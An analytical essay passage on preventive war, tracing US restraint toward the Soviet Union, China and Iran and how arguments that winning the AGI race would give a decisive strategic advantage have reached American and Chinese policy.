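A different norm concerns nuclear weapons themselves. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a widespread revulsion against these weapons grew after Hiroshima and came to inhibit American leaders from using them. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint, because the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. In her account, the taboo was still forming during the Korean War, when practical objections also mattered.

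The two norms forbid different things:

| Act | Breaks the norm against preventive war | Breaks the nuclear taboo |
|---|---|---|
| An atomic attack on the Soviet Union in 1948, with no Soviet attack coming | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bombs on Chinese troops in Korea | No | Yes |
| Conventional bombing of a reactor, as at Osirak | Yes | No |

While only the United States had atomic weapons, a serious American attack on the Soviet Union would have had to use them. A preventive war would therefore have broken both the norm against preventive war and the norm against using atomic weapons, which makes it easy to credit one norm with restraint that the other produced.

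In February 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that the Soviets had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. Holloway quotes Eisenhower telling the National Security Council the next month that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Their complaints imply that the restraint existed, but both men saw it as an obstacle, which suggests that they did not share the standard behind it.

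British leaders took the taboo more seriously. In a note on talks with Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that December, Dulles (1953) recorded their fear that the United States would take action "morally repellant to most of the world". The talks were about how to answer an enemy attack, not whether to start a war. Churchill and Eden hoped the Americans would wait for public opinion to develop before replying with atomic weapons, and they expected it to develop quickly. They therefore thought the taboo could give way within days of an enemy attack.

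A year later the National Security Council (1954) received NSC 5440, a draft of basic policy in which the government, at least on paper, accepted the norm against starting wars but not the one against using nuclear weapons. The draft said the United States should "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". The paragraph before that left open the use of nuclear weapons even in a local conflict, if it would end the aggression quickly and serve American interests.

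Later survey experiments suggest that the public may hold the nuclear taboo only weakly. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but avoid an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. More than half preferred the nuclear strike. People may be more willing to support a strike in a hypothetical than in a real crisis, and leaders may be more inhibited than voters, but the result makes it harder to attribute presidents' restraint to public revulsion alone.

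### The bombs, the crews and the Red Army

The case that military limits prevented a preventive war starts with the small American stockpile of atomic bombs and the difficulty of using it. The historian David Rosenberg reports in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that through 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry atomic bombs, and all of them belonged to one group in New Mexico. The bombs were kept in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds, so a crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist it in.

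The bomber crews were not ready either. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the Strategic Air Command, ordered them to stage a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. He later recalled that not one aircraft finished the mission as briefed. Holloway notes that the B-29 bombers Truman sent to Europe during the Berlin crisis in July 1948 could not carry atomic bombs, so the best-known atomic signal of the American monopoly was partly a bluff.

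Suppose, though, that everything had worked. The Joint Chiefs had a committee under General Hubert Harmon examine that case, and it reported on 12 May 1949. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that bombers would carry out the whole planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. The plan called for 133 bombs, more than twice as many as the country had owned the summer before. They estimated that:

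- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- The attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, destroy the roots of communism or critically weaken its leaders' control.
- Most Soviet people would take the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreign powers, and would become more willing to fight.

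The Soviet Union had lost many times that number of people in the war against Germany and still won, so the committee's doubts about surrender were well founded. Even so, Harmon and colleagues thought an atomic offensive was the only way to do serious damage quickly, which gave the Air Force a reason to want more bombs and to use them early once a war had begun.

Meanwhile the Red Army would have marched west. The emergency war plan of December 1949 incorporated the committee's conclusion that bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union. According to Holloway, its planners expected the Western allies to lose continental Europe, retreat to Britain and North Africa, and then retake the continent in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. An American president who started the war would have been accepting the occupation of countries that the United States had just promised to defend under the North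 Atlantic Treaty.

American war plans depended on foreign airfields, and as late as 1954 NSC 5440 stated that American strategy relied on allies for bases, especially for bombers. Allied disapproval could therefore stop a war for a practical reason, whether or not American leaders cared about it morally. The allies made their disapproval clear. When Truman gave the impression in November 1950 that General MacArthur might decide to use the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance.

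According to a State Department record, Dulles explained the British position at a later Council meeting. Robert Sprague, in a report on continental defence, had suggested three ways for the United States to deal with the Soviet atomic threat: very strong defences, preventive war, or conventional forces to match Russia's. Dulles said that none of these was open to Britain, which therefore felt compelled to promote peaceful coexistence. Churchill is a good example of how exposure to attack changed minds. The Office of Net Assessment study names him and Russell among those who had seen the logic of preventive war during the American nuclear monopoly. In March 1954, when he was prime minister again, Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would obliterate several million Londoners.

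After a victory, the United States would also have had to govern the Soviet Union. *America's Cold Warrior*, the biography of Paul Nitze, says that he tried to define American aims for a war with the Soviet Union in a paper called NSC 79 but never finished it. Project Control later included an "administration" phase, but nobody in the late 1940s had an approved plan for governing more than 180 million people across eleven time zones.

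### What NSC 68 ruled out, and why

*NSC-68*, the policy paper Nitze's team wrote in April 1950, cited both norms and military limits as reasons against preventive war. It considered four courses: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid military build-up. On war, the team first wrote that it "goes without saying" that Americans generally found preventive war unacceptable. They then presented the case for it fairly. Its supporters held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world. Some added that free countries might be unable to mobilise except in the crisis of a war, an argument the team called powerful "in the light of history".

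NSC-68 followed the Harmon committee's reasoning in its military argument against preventive war. It argued that the United States could attack only with atomic weapons, that the attack would probably not make the Kremlin give in, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. A long war would then wreck the free institutions that the United States was trying to protect.

NSC 68 also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. The public would probably support the war once it had begun, but responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just or that the government had honestly tried to find a peaceful settlement. It would be difficult to create a decent international order afterwards, and victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological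 conflict. NSC 68 called these considerations "no less weighty because they are imponderable" and concluded that they ruled out a surprise attack.

So the text makes the moral and political reasons sufficient by themselves. Most of them, however, concern how other people would judge the war and what their judgement would cost. The drafters did not simply write that killing millions of people who had not attacked anyone was wrong. In this form a norm works like an extra cost. If N is the price of breaking it, striking first looks better than waiting only when

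C1 + N < q × C2.

In the earlier example of an easy victory, war now does 2 units of harm and war later does 40. Without a norm, striking looks better once the chance of a later war passes 0.05. If breaking a norm adds 8 units to the harm of striking, the threshold rises to 0.25. It would also rise to 0.25 without a norm if war now did 10 units of harm. The absence of a war therefore doesn't show whether a norm or the expected harm of fighting prevented it.

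Preemption was still permissible if the attack was "demonstrably in the nature of a counter-attack" to a blow already on its way or about to be delivered. Nitze's team thought modern weapons had made landing the first blow more valuable and wanted the United States to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack arrived. The word "demonstrably" makes the standard fairly strict, and it allows less latitude than the Crossroads board's talk of a potential enemy.

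*NSC-68* also ruled out Russell's policy. It stated as a fact, without explanation, that the American government was unwilling to use its lead in atomic weapons to threaten Soviet leaders into agreements. One possible explanation is the limits on American power, since a government that expected to lose Western Europe would have been bluffing. But a bluff that works never has to be carried out, and the refusal even to try one fits a country that did not want to be seen making such demands.

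The paper's moral language is weaker evidence of private conviction than its "top secret" stamp suggests, because Nitze was writing partly for an audience outside the government. According to his biography, he meant its appeals to freedom to persuade Congress and the public, and he hoped Truman would release it to build support for higher defence spending, though it stayed secret until 1975.

### Timing

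If military limits alone explained restraint, preventive war should have become more likely as those limits eased. The American government has since declassified the stockpile figures below.

| Period | American bombs | Main obstacle to a preventive war | What leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1948 | 9 to 50 | Too few bombs, aircraft and trained crews | Truman made no explicit atomic threat against the Soviet Union |
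| 1949–1950 | About 170 to 300 | Bombing would neither defeat the Soviet Union nor save Western Europe | Truman's advisers rejected war |
| 1952–1953 | About 840 to 1,170 | Europe still exposed, and a small Soviet arsenal | Truman and Eisenhower considered war privately |
| 1954 | About 1,700 | The Soviet Union could seriously damage the United States | Eisenhower and his advisers rejected war |

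Before 1950, military limits are enough to explain why the United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union. It had fifty unassembled bombs and no way to hold the Rhine, which was reason enough to avoid war without any moral objection, so we can learn almost nothing from these years about how strong the norm was. By 1954 there was again a sufficient practical reason. NSC 5440 estimated that the Soviet Union could already do widespread damage to American allies and serious damage to the United States, and that within about five years it could strike a crippling blow.

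If a norm ever held back a president who might otherwise have started a preventive war, it was probably in 1952 or 1953. The build-up that began with the Korean War had given the United States a large arsenal, while the Soviet one was still small. But Western Europe was still exposed to Soviet attack, so military limits may also explain the restraint in those years.

### What presidents wrote in private

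Truman was more warlike in his private papers than in his memoirs. In January 1952, frustrated by the armistice talks in Korea, he wrote in a journal that the right approach would be to give Moscow a ten-day ultimatum. If the Soviets refused, he wrote, it would mean all-out war and the elimination of Moscow, Leningrad, Beijing, Shanghai and other cities. This was a harsher form of Russell's policy, although the United States was already fighting China and regarded Moscow as the sponsor of that war. Truman never sent the ultimatum, and he may have been venting. Still, he is unlikely to have written it if he simply thought it foolish to try to stop war by war.

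Eisenhower's memorandum to Dulles of 8 September 1953, listed in the State Department's *United States National Security Policy* collection, is more considered. He wrote that if the contest continued indefinitely, the cost of staying armed would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

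He had reversed the moral argument against preventive war by suggesting that duty might demand one. His reasoning is also closer to Fearon's model than to the simple sum, because he feared that the peace itself would become unbearable and was not predicting a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had tested its intermediate hydrogen bomb less than four weeks earlier.

The subject also came up in the Council. A State Department record of 7 October 1953 shows Treasury Secretary George Humphrey asking what kind of threat the budget should assume. One possibility he raised was that the United States "might be compelled to attack the Soviet Union". Since he could raise this at such a meeting, the norm had not made preventive war literally unthinkable.

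However, at least one senior officer used moral language in private. Rosenberg found that in May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately precipitating war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this violated the country's founding principles and that most Americans would find it abhorrent. The objection suited the Army's interests, since it was losing money to the Air Force, but Ridgway could have made a purely military argument instead. Similarly, when the president's advisers secretly discussed a surprise air strike on Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Robert Kennedy compared it with Pearl Harbor.

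Eisenhower settled the question in January 1955, when he approved a final version of NSC 5440 that kept the rejection of preventive war. His advisers had discussed the paper on 21 December 1954. The drafters gave mainly practical reasons for caution. In a bracketed passage, whose wording was still under discussion, they warned against provocative acts that would cost the government public support if it later had to fight. They added that if Soviet leaders concluded that the United States was bent on aggressive war, those leaders might feel they had no choice but to start a war themselves.

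### Speech, study and decision

That warning helps explain why the Air Force removed General Anderson for what he told a newspaper, while General Kenney, who had put similar advice in a secret letter, kept his command. It also helps explain why Project Control could begin at the same university less than three years after Anderson's removal. If the norm forbade preventive war itself, officials enforced it selectively.

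The norm against preventive war governed speech more than planning. Some of the punishment for advocating such a war publicly had nothing to do with morality, since a general who boasts about destroying Soviet bomb factories frightens allies and gives Moscow a reason to strike first. Planning does not show that the norm affected only speech, because a government may study what a preventive war would involve so that it can reject the idea with confidence.

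Keeping the advocates quiet may also have affected decisions indirectly. A preventive war needed a public ready to support it, as Colonel Deichelmann had recognised in 1948, and officials who could not argue for one in public could not build that support. Each president who privately considered the option would have had to announce it to a country that had heard its own government call the idea un-American.

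The best explanation therefore depends on the date. American military weakness was enough to explain restraint until about 1950, and fear of Soviet retaliation was enough from about 1954. In between, the norm against preventive war probably mattered more, along with the danger to Western Europe and the opposition of allies. However, no known document shows a president who judged that a preventive war would succeed and refused it because it was wrong. The Soviet Union was too strong to provide such a case, so weaker countries are a better test of the norm.

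### China, 1963–1964

In the early 1960s China was poor, had quarrelled with Moscow and was close to testing its first atomic bomb. It could not strike the United States. American policy still rejected preventive war. At the end of the 1950s, the National Security Council had repeated in a report that such a war was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies, whether against Chinese or Soviet military power.

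In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) used declassified records to reconstruct the Kennedy administration's response to China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy took the Chinese bomb very seriously, and his officials considered diplomatic pressure, sabotage, raids by Chinese Nationalist commandos from Taiwan, and air attack. In July 1963 Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

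Under President Johnson, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson reviewed the case for an attack in the spring of 1964. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance in Asia enough to justify the political damage and military risks. He expected American forces to remain far superior and China to be reluctant to use the bomb, since doing so would bring China's own destruction. He also doubted that the United States knew where all the important plants were. He was right, because American intelligence expected a plutonium bomb and the Chinese built theirs with enriched uranium.

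On 15 September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they did not favour "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action" against China's nuclear installations at that time. They preferred to let the test take place. They would reconsider attacking the installations if the United States were already fighting China for another reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow about acting together. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

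The word "unprovoked" in that decision suggests that the advisers still saw a drawback in attacking without a pretext, and "unilateral" suggests that Soviet agreement would have reduced it. They had no absolute objection to destroying another country's nuclear programme. But Kennedy and Johnson left China alone when it could not retaliate against American cities, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain their restraint. The risk of a large war in Asia, poor intelligence and a reassuring view of what China would do with the bomb probably explain more of it than the norm against preventive attack does. An election was also seven weeks away, and Johnson was presenting himself as the cautious candidate.

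In his review, Robert Johnson asked what China could actually do with its new weapon, a question that advocates of preventive war usually left out. He rejected an attack by lowering his estimate of C2, rather than by arguing that an attack would be wrong or would fail completely. The United States has now lived with a nuclear-armed China for more than sixty years.

### Iran, 2025–2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and Israel's leaders said it could build a bomb within months. But the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. No nuclear attack was imminent, so by the definitions used here the strikes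 on the nuclear programme were preventive, although Israel called its attack preemptive.

The norm against preventive war did little to protect Iran from attack by Israel and the United States. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing "dirty work" for all of its friends. The United States Senate rejected a resolution that would have required Congress to approve further action. A CNN poll found that 56 per cent of Americans disapproved of the American strikes, but their disapproval came afterwards and did the president little political harm. Both countries used conventional weapons, so the attacks did not break the nuclear taboo.

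Several things made Iran an easier target than China had been. Precision weapons could reach buried plants without killing large numbers of civilians. No great power was prepared to fight for Iran. Its air defences were weak, and Israel, an American ally, had already started the war. Iran had also signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the day before Israel attacked, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found it in breach of its obligations to inspectors. China had broken no such promise in 1964, so an attack on it would have been harder to defend by Walzer's standard.

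Israel could also argue that it was already at war, since Iran had armed groups that fought it and had fired missiles at it twice in 2024. Kenney and Burnham had made the same argument about the Soviet Union, but Israel's case was stronger because Iran had attacked it directly.

The strikes did not end the danger. Iran stopped cooperating fully with inspectors, who could no longer verify what had happened to some 440 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, until a ceasefire in April. An attacker may incur C1 more than once if its rival can recover.

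Silverstone's view that the norm had decayed by the 1990s fits both these events and the invasion of Iraq. The military explanation also fits, because Iran was weak enough to attack without unacceptable losses and the Soviet Union never was. China was between the two, and it escaped attack largely because its bomb was judged unlikely to matter much. The cases suggest that the norm somewhat discourages attacks on weaker states, but seldom enough to protect them from a government that thinks the danger is great and expects to lose little by attacking.

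The norm still affected what officials said. President Trump cited imminent threats from Iran to justify the attack of February 2026. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Israel had been about to attack, that Iran would have responded by hitting American forces, and that the United States had acted first to reduce its losses. On that account, the American attack was preemptive because Israel's planned preventive attack would have put American forces in imminent danger.

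## How far decisive-advantage arguments have reached governments

Three ideas have reached governments to different degrees: that the United States is racing China to build advanced AI, that the winner will dominate the world, and that a government should attack or disable a rival's AI projects. An official can believe the first without the second, or the first two without the third. Winning a race with China is American policy. The claim that victory would be decisive has reached a congressional commission, the vice president and perhaps the president, usually with little supporting argument. Analysts outside government have studied attacks on a rival's AI projects, but no known public document shows a government adopting a policy of striking first.

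### From Bostrom's book to the companies

Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014. The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good, has an entry on the term that keeps the core of his definition, including the words "complete world domination". Amadori and colleagues quote this entry alongside statements by AI developers and strategists, so readers can compare their wording.

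Some company founders knew the book well. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to a pitch document TechCrunch obtained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the idea to countries in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He hoped democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. He used "durable advantage" again in a January 2025 essay supporting limits on chip exports to China.

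Bostrom had concluded instead that developers should collaborate. But an investor or government that hears the leader will stay ahead forever has a reason to pay for a lead.

This link meets the four tests of diffusion fairly well. Bostrom wrote first, and at least one important founder read him. The evidence from wording is mixed. Researchers still use Bostrom's exact phrase, but Amodei's "durable advantage" could just as easily come from business, where companies seek leads that competitors cannot erode. Company leaders could therefore have reached that part of the argument without Bostrom. The idea clearly spread from Bostrom to AI researchers, and it probably influenced the companies too.

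### Former laboratory staff and their readers

Aschenbrenner's essays on the coming AI race appeared in June 2024. Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, recommended them on social media that September. Her post shows that the argument had reached someone close to him, but not that he read it or that it changed his mind.

There is better evidence that these arguments reached Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, the United States and China race to superintelligence, and American officials draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved"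 to Chinese AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had written their scenario largely as a warning about losing control of AI, but Vance's answer gave a reason to be wary of stopping its development. He may have held this view before he read the scenario, since American politicians had been worrying about Chinese technology for years. Vance was close to the decisions, but he was only discussing them here, and he did not suggest attacking anything.

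### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went much further in November 2024. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners proposed two measures, neither of which concerned safety or control. The government would sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges companies to fill those orders before others.

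The evidence for this recommendation is thin. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission chapter that contains it, draws on a February 2024 hearing, expert consultations and open sources. Its key findings support the general claim that China competes with the United States in AI. China was investing heavily and developing military uses such as autonomous vehicles and decision-making tools, but with "mixed success". The United States led in models, total computing power and, with its allies, advanced chips.

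None of these findings concerns a Chinese attempt to build AGI. The full report is almost 800 pages long and mentions AGI only where the commissioners recommend racing to build it. But Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. Trump later made him an under secretary of state.

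The claim that winning would be decisive gets even less support. The commissioners write that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with "first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power. They do not show that AGI is such a technology. They also define AGI inconsistently, first requiring a system to be at least as good as people and then requiring it to surpass the best human minds at every task, and they refer elsewhere to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

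The evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced the recommendation is weak. He had predicted a government AGI project five months before it, and the commissioners used the AI community's term, AGI. But there is no known channel between him and the Commission, and the only hearing the Commission names as a basis for the chapter took place before he published. The comparison with the Manhattan Project need not have come from him either, because Altman had told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017.

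This comparison is only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced the commission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commission he influenced would choose it 60 per cent of the time, and one he did not influence would choose it 40 per cent of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of influence should then raise that to only 60 per cent on seeing the comparison. The commissioners also had their own reasons to want a lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had already said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies.

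The commissioners' recommendation was official advice, but Congress has not publicly created the programme they wanted. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research, and building AGI before China is not its stated aim.

### RAND and the question of attack

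As in the 1950s, RAND is the organization best placed to connect theorists with the Pentagon. Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and later in the Biden White House. *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, discusses sudden military breakthroughs from AI. Amadori and colleagues combine Mitre and Predd's examples with Aschenbrenner's in one list, which includes new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable a country's ability to retaliate, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

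RAND published disagreement about decisive advantage as well as the case for it. *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 volume edited by Mitre, Predd and others, included Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrents could survive even superintelligence. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argued that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable.

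Two RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also examined the risk of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Estimates of that risk vary enormously, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Burdette and his co-authors at the low end and Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high end. The disagreement is partly about whether governments will believe that AI can give a rival a decisive advantage, and partly about whether they would risk nuclear war to stop the rival from gaining it.

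By 2026 researchers at RAND and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, were also writing about restraint. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a strategy in which the United States shows that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to. Think tanks that have studied both attack and reassurance have closer ties to government than an internet forum does, since government agencies pay for much of RAND's research, but no public plan or order is known to repeat the studies' conclusions.

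Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, both had close ties to the American government. Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI from 2018 to 2021, and Wang's company sold its services to the Pentagon. Even so, no government has publicly adopted the proposal. MAIM depends on every major power being able to stop any other from dominating through AI, while American policy is to dominate. Adopting it would be awkward for the current administration, which cannot easily promise voters victory while accepting that China may sabotage American data centres to prevent it.

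### What the Pentagon has begun

The American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Congress told the committee to study AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI, and to consider what adversaries were doing in the field. This fully qualifies as official study, because Congress assigned the question by law to people who plan for war, though it did not tell them to conclude that AGI would be decisive.

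In 2025 the Pentagon also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all hope to build AGI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Patell and Guest mention these contracts to answer the objection that only companies, not the American government, are racing to build powerful AI. A foreign government might reasonably expect the Pentagon to buy whatever the companies invent. But the contracts show demand for useful AI, not a plan for superintelligence, and no known public document explains what American forces would do if China came close to building superintelligence.

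### "Whoever wins AI wins"

The Trump administration adopted the race as policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opened with a race for global dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. The president's own statements are stronger but vaguer:

- **July 2026.** Trump told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) summarised this as a belief that the leader would gain "a decisive global advantage", but those were the Indian news agency's words.
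- **13 September 2026.** In Ireland, Trump said that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". As *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) recounts, this came a day after Amodei said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up.
- **14 September 2026.** Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown.
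- **4 December 2026.** Trump called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* (2026).

The slogan fits Bostrom's idea, but it also fits an ordinary contest for markets and jobs. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) describes the September post, in which Trump was also defending data centres and the investment they bring. He has not said what the winner could do to the loser. His words are therefore good evidence that he accepts the race, but weak evidence that he expects a decisive military advantage. They still have practical effects, because he uses them to explain why he opposes most regulation.

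### Who told Washington about the race

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology companies and investors as "power brokers" in the supposed AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their observation that a story about such a race has taken hold in the United States.

The companies easily pass two of the four tests. Altman was talking about a Chinese race to AGI years before the Commission or Trump did, and company leaders had many meetings at which they could repeat the claim. The wording is weaker evidence, because any politician might say "beat China". Officials also had their own reasons. American strategy had treated China as a major rival since 2017, and Sullivan's remark about keeping a large lead concerned chips, not AGI. The companies probably told officials that AGI was the prize,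 but officials already saw China as a competitor.

In September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, but Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" and went on talking about China. If he had simply been repeating what AI companies told him, he might have softened when several of their leaders changed their message. His response suggests that an idea can outlast the support of people who helped to spread it. However, other companies still had reasons to encourage him. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had published an essay that stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

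### The "Super Intelligence" dialogue

Later that month Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a name that sounds as if Bostrom's concerns had reached the highest level of government.

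Decisive-advantage arguments had mostly not reached governments. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had started calling all AI "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House maintained both sides had agreed to use the new name. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes no such agreement. A future historian who searched American documents for "super intelligence" could easily mistake the change of name for evidence that these arguments had spread.

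The agreement was still meaningful progress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel before the summit, and some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Separately, the Chinese and American armed forces agreed to finalize a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

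At the summit, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Each took a similar position again in Shenzhen in November, and Euronews summed up the difference in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how the new agreement would work.

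An agreement of this kind reduces the danger that a machine will start a war by mistake. It does little about the motive for preventive war, because it puts no limit on how powerful an AI either country may build. Either president could order an attack on data centres while keeping humans fully in charge. A channel for discussing incidents might help more, since one government could use it to ask about an alarming project before deciding whether to sabotage it.

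### Chinese views

Chinese leaders have long wanted to lead in AI. The State Council's 2017 national plan aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" and reach world-leading levels by 2030. Wanting to lead in an important industry does not imply expecting one AI system to decide the balance of power.

The Commission had every reason to stress Chinese ambition, yet it described an effort driven partly by fear. Xi wanted China to seize the "high ground" of innovation, but he also wanted to end its dependence on "chokepoint" technologies that Western countries control. In March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up self-reliance. These worries would make American talk of permanent dominance alarming to Chinese leaders, but they do not show that those leaders believe in a decisive advantage or are racing to superintelligence to get one.

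Chinese military researchers have followed foreign AI companies for years. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that these researchers repeatedly linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power. One example was the program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo had no military purpose and DeepMind was based in London, but DeepMind belonged to an American company. Chinese officials may therefore take an American laboratory's boast as a statement of American policy.

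Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt three things: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy its rivals. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of each at 0.5, assuming the ones before it are true. They would then estimate the chance that the United States will threaten China's survival at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13 per cent. If American speeches about victory lead them to raise the second figure to 0.9 and the third to 0.8, their estimate rises to 36 per cent. Speeches could therefore make an attack on American AI projects look more attractive to China even if the technology has not changed and no American official is considering an attack on Chinese projects.

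No known official Chinese document calls for attacking American AI projects or claims that the first country to build superintelligence will control the world. Chinese academics may have written about both ideas in journals that few foreigners read.

### The distance each claim has travelled

| Date | Document or statement | Status | There is a race | Winning is decisive | Attack or disable a rival first |
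|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner's essays | Discussion | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | The Commission's recommendation | Official advice, not adopted | Yes | Asserted | No |
| 2025 | RAND's papers | Study outside government | Yes | Disputed | Studied |
| March 2025 | MAIM | Discussion | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sabotage |
| May 2025 | Vance's interview | Discussion | Yes | Implied | No |
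| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy | Yes | Implied by "dominance" | No |
| December 2025 | Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Official study | Partly | Left open | No |
| July–December 2026 | Trump's remarks | Discussion, in support of policy | Yes | Implied | No |
| September and November 2026 | Talks between Trump and Xi | Policy, with few details | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |

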